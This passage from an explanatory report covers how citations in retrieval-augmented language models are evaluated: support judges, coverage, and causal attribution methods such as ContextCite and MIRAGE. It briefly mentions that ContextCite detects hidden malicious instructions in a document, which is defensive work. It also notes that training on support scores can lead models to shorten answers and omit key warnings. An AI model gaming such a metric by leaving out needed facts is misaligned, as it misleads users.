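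People should then check a sample of outputs from both models without knowing which model wrote them. A judge that was accurate on the original outputs may be less accurate on the new ones, as Roit found. In the study by Pham's team, Gemma agreed with human labels on 85.5% of the original models' sentences and 90.8% of ASC's, so there was no sign that training had exploited Gemma's errors.

Small audits can miss real changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in unsupported sentences from 33% to 25%, a developer needs about 500 independently sampled sentences from each model. Checking both models on the same questions can reduce this number.

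Error rates need to be reported with the number of supported authored sentences per answer, because a model that writes less can have a better error rate while producing fewer of these sentences. Average length and the share of copied words show whether the model may have shortened its answers or copied more. To find vacuous sentences, a developer can run the judge again with the question in place of the source and look for sentences it still marks as supported.

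Evaluators should count refusals separately for questions the sources answer and questions they don't. A single refusal rate would make ASC look like an improvement on the original model, even though many of the refusals ASC removed were correct.

Coverage measures how much of a good answer the model provides. Pham's team split reference answers into key points and had Gemma check how many each answer conveyed. On average, the original models covered 45.0% of the points, compared with 46.8% after training with ASC, 42.0% with the KL penalty and 31.4% with the copy penalty. Coverage requires reference answers, which three of the five question sets had. Without them, people or a held-out judge can compare whole answers, provided they see the question as well as the sources.

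## What a support judgement does not establish

Even a judge that made no mistakes would establish only that a source supports a statement. The source could be wrong, the model might not have used it, and the answer could leave out what the reader most needs to know.

### Supported by a poor source

Suppose a user asks whether a drug shortens colds. The system retrieves five trials. One found that colds ended a day sooner, and the other four found no effect. The system answers "In a clinical trial, the drug shortened colds by a day" and cites the first trial. The statement passes AIS. It would still pass if the researchers had invented their data or the journal had since retracted the paper, because raters must ignore whether a source is trustworthy. The other four trials don't affect the judgement either, because the rater checks only the cited one.

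Following a source closely can do harm when the source is wrong. GopherCite gave a false answer about Red Bull because the slogan it quoted was never meant literally. On FaithEval, some of the higher scores of the models that Long's team trained to copy came from repeating false statements.

Xu and colleagues tested how citations change with the passages a model receives. On two sets of questions, they reranked the search results so that more of the relevant passages reached the model, and the citations often improved. On a third set, they removed the irrelevant passages, which did not help. Finding relevant passages seems to matter more than filtering out irrelevant ones. But the experiment did not vary the passages' reliability, so it does not show what happens when a relevant passage is wrong.

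Measuring source quality separately from support, as Rashkin and colleagues intended, makes errors easier to fix. The developer needs better sources when a supported statement is false and a better model when a statement is unsupported. The two measures are also easy to combine. If 90% of the statements that pass the support check are actually supported, and the sources are right about 95% of those, then at least 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the statements that pass are true.

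Rating each source would not solve the problem with the five trials, however, because all of them may be sound. Checking the answer against every retrieved passage helps only if the answer makes a claim strong enough to contradict one of them. "The drug shortens colds" conflicts with the other four trials, but "in a clinical trial, the drug shortened colds" does not.

### Support and cause

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) separates two meanings of attribution. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution identifies sources that caused the model to produce it. AIS and entailment models test only for support, so they can accept a citation that supports the answer even if the language model produced that answer from memory.

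A passage can also cause a model to make a statement that the passage doesn't support, for example when the model misreads it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *ContextCite* that a search for support may then find nothing, while a contributive method, which looks for what caused the statement, can find the misread passage and help someone correct the error.

Support is enough for a reader who opens the source and checks it. Whether the model took its answer from the source matters more to readers who cannot judge the source themselves, and to developers who want to know what correcting a document will do. If the model answered from memory, the correction may not change the answer.

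### Removing parts of the input

The most direct test of cause is to remove text from the input and see what changes. ContextCite does this in four steps:

1. Remove a random selection of sentences, each with a 50% chance.
2. Measure the probability that the model now gives to its original statement.
3. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a score for each sentence, so that the scores of the sentences left in predict the log-odds of the statement.

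The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). The fitting method sets most scores to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 rounds were enough to score 98 sentences.

Removing sentences at random has an advantage over removing one passage at a time. Suppose the model has two relevant passages. If one gives Harrison's birth date and the other gives the album's release date, the model needs both to calculate his age, but if each passage states his age, either is enough.

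| | Both passages needed | Either passage enough |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the statement with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability with only one | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score from removing one at a time | 4.4 each | 0 each |
| Score from random removal | 2.2 each | 2.2 each |

Removing one passage at a time gives no credit to either of two good sources that say the same thing. Removing passages at random credits both, but the scores are the same whether the model needed both passages or either one was enough.

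ContextCite's scores predict the effect of removing text well. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared predicted and actual effects for Llama 3 8B on five datasets and found rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.97. The method can also expose tampering. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a document, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

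A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may already have learned what the passage says. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts, then asked them questions with six passages each, three from those texts and three from others. They scored the passages with ContextCite and three similar methods. The passage rankings before and after fine-tuning had an agreement of only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. When the team used the scores to guess which passages the model had already learned, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

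None of the methods was designed for that last task, and the models may have seen some of the other texts in their original training. A low score can be correct if the model would have written the same sentence without the passage. But it doesn't show that the passage fails to support the sentence, and it isn't a reason to drop a good citation.

### Tracing influence through the model

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a method that needs fewer runs. MIRAGE compares the model's probabilities for each token of the answer with and without the retrieved documents, and selects the tokens whose probabilities shift most. For each selected token, it calculates how sensitive the model's choice was to each word in the documents, then cites the documents that contain the most influential words.

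In a test on short answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human labels 86.7% of the time. The AutoAIS model agreed 84.2% of the time when the text was translated into English and 68.0% without translation. But the human labels recorded whether a document supported the answer, not whether the model had used it. The result shows that influence is a good predictor of support, but it provides little evidence of how accurately MIRAGE measures influence.

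One of their examples shows why a second kind of evidence is useful. A model wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms. According to the source, the code stops the siren after a false alarm. The AutoAIS model accepted this source as support, probably because the wording was similar, while MIRAGE found no document that had influenced the sentence. When the model instead wrote that a person can cancel the alarm at the keypad, MIRAGE cited the right document.

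*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) reports a gap between the documents a model cites and those that influence it. The 3-billion-parameter model in the study answered 53.5% of 7,405 questions correctly, and its citations matched the expected articles with an average F1 of 71.6%. To save computation, the researchers did not test influence in this run by removing documents, so the evidence for the gap comes from one question, whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model cited the two right articles. When the researchers removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn, they classified one cited article as weakly influential and seven uncited documents as influential.

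This example is weak evidence. The influence score runs from 0 to 1 and depends mostly on how many of the answer's words change. The ten scores averaged 0.97, so even the lowest was at least 0.65. Removing almost any document changed most of the wording, and the "weak" article was weak only relative to the others. The threshold was also the median of the ten scores, so at least half of the documents would count as influential whatever the model did.

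### Planting words in another passage

If a model cites a passage because it used that passage, adding a few stray words to a different one should not move the citation. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite its sources. They took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to another document and asked the question again. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and also measured how often the model cited the same passage without the added words. These are the results on Natural Questions:

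| Passage that received the words | Command R+ cited it (%) | Qwen cited it (%) | Qwen cited it without the words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a random document or another question | 12 | 10.8 | 0 |
| Retrieved but not cited | 57 | 14.0 | 0 |
| Already cited for another sentence | 55 | 84.1 | 100 |

The last row shows why the comparison is necessary. For Qwen, that row counts a citation anywhere in the answer, and the model had already cited all of these passages before the words were added. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the matching sentence, the added words raised the rate by 11 to 20 points, depending on the dataset. Wallat's team made no such comparison, so their 55% is hard to interpret.

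The rates of 57% and 14% for passages that the model had retrieved but not cited could differ because of the models, the choice of words or the counting method. Wallat's team counted only answers that repeated the original phrase. Qwen's rates on three other datasets were 2.9%, 9.1% and 14.8%.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. The training brought no detectable improvement, though the test would probably have caught a change of about seven points. The agents had to use the passages they were given, so the result does not cover citations from their own searches.

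These rates do not measure the share of citations that are unfaithful, because a citation that moves does not show where the original answer came from. The model may also have answered from memory even when the citation stays in place.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what makes Llama-3.1-8B add a citation. They ran each question once with a relevant sentence and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which changed whether the model cited. One important signal was a name that appeared in both the document and the question, such as "Uganda" when the question asked for its capital. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers.

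Citing and answering may therefore be partly separate processes. But the irrelevant sentences came from other facts chosen at random, so a matching name was usually enough to tell relevant sentences from irrelevant ones. A harder test would use a sentence about Uganda that does not name its capital.

### The case against entailment as a measure of citations

Xu and colleagues argue that entailment is a poor measure of citation quality even when the entailment judgement is correct. Because it doesn't account for passages the model could have cited but didn't, it gives full credit to a weak source when a better one was available, and none to a partly supporting source even when nothing better existed. An entailment check can also reject a sentence that reasons from earlier ones, such as one answer's conclusion that an Oreo without its filling has 21.6 calories, even if the calculation and its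 sources are sound.

Their automatic alternative, CiteEval-Auto, has GPT-4o follow the same steps as the human annotators, from classifying each sentence to editing and rating its citations. A second rating comes from a formula that weights each type of edit by its effect on human ratings, and the final score combines the two. The table shows how closely several measures correlate with the human ratings:

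| Measure | Judge | Single statements | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS recall | T5 | 0.409 | 0.223 |
| AttrScore, strict version | GPT-4o | 0.449 | 0.221 |
| Entailment-based recall | GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| CiteEval-Auto | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.668 |

CiteEval-Auto is clearly the closest to the human ratings. Much of its lead over AutoAIS on single statements may come from the stronger model, because more than half of that lead disappears when GPT-4o judges entailment. The raters' guidelines also penalise redundant citations and reward credible ones, and CiteEval-Auto's prompt contains similar guidelines. The comparison therefore tests AutoAIS partly on qualities it was not designed to measure.

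Results also depend on whether uncited statements are included. When Xu's team left them out, the correlation for single statements fell to 0.469 for CiteEval-Auto and 0.227 for AutoAIS recall, so much of the agreement in the main test probably came from detecting missing citations. Leaving them out can also raise a system's score. LongCite-9B, a model trained to cite, scored 0.843 on the statements it cited but 0.564 when uncited statements counted against it.

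The annotators' edits suggest that support was still the main problem. They kept 68% of citations unchanged. Another 18% of their actions deleted a misleading citation or added missing evidence, and 7% added a further source for credibility. Fewer than 3% replaced a relevant source with a better one. The case in which a physics book should have replaced a science fiction script was therefore unusual, at least among these passages.

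AIS, the simpler test, is the better starting point for most evaluations. A low support score has only one meaning, and the test needs only the cited passages. CiteEval needs every retrieved passage, which users of commercial search engines usually cannot see. An evaluator can add CiteEval's most useful step to AIS by first setting aside sentences that only repeat the question or reason from earlier sentences, then testing the rest for support. Facts from the model's own knowledge should still be tested, and should fail.

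### What an answer leaves out

Suppose a leaflet says that a medicine relieves pain in most patients and is dangerous with alcohol. An answer that mentions only the pain relief and cites the leaflet has perfect citation recall and precision, because both measures assess only what the answer contains, not what it omits. Training a model on support can make omissions more common, since the model may learn to give shorter answers that score higher.

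Researchers also use "completeness" to describe whether an answer has all the citations it needs, as opposed to all the facts. Wallat and colleagues describe an answer that says a character in the novel "The Choice" was in a coma for three months. It has five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice" but none for "three months", the only fact the user had asked for. The models that Buchmann and Gurevych tested often answered correctly but cited only part of the evidence.

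Omissions lower an answer's coverage, the share of key points it conveys. An entailment model can measure coverage with the roles reversed, so that the answer is the premise and each key point is a hypothesis. The key points can come from a reference answer, as in the evaluation by Pham's team, or from the sources, in which case they should draw on all the retrieved sources, not just the cited ones. For the question about colds, a list with one finding from each trial would give the answer a coverage of one in five. Coverage can reveal selective use of evidence that checks of support and source quality both miss.

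A simple average treats every point as equally important. An answer that conveys nine of ten points scores 90% even if the missing one is the warning about alcohol. Evaluators can mark such points as required and fail any answer that omits them. They also need to limit length or ask people how useful the answer is, because a system that copied every source in full would score perfectly on both support and coverage.
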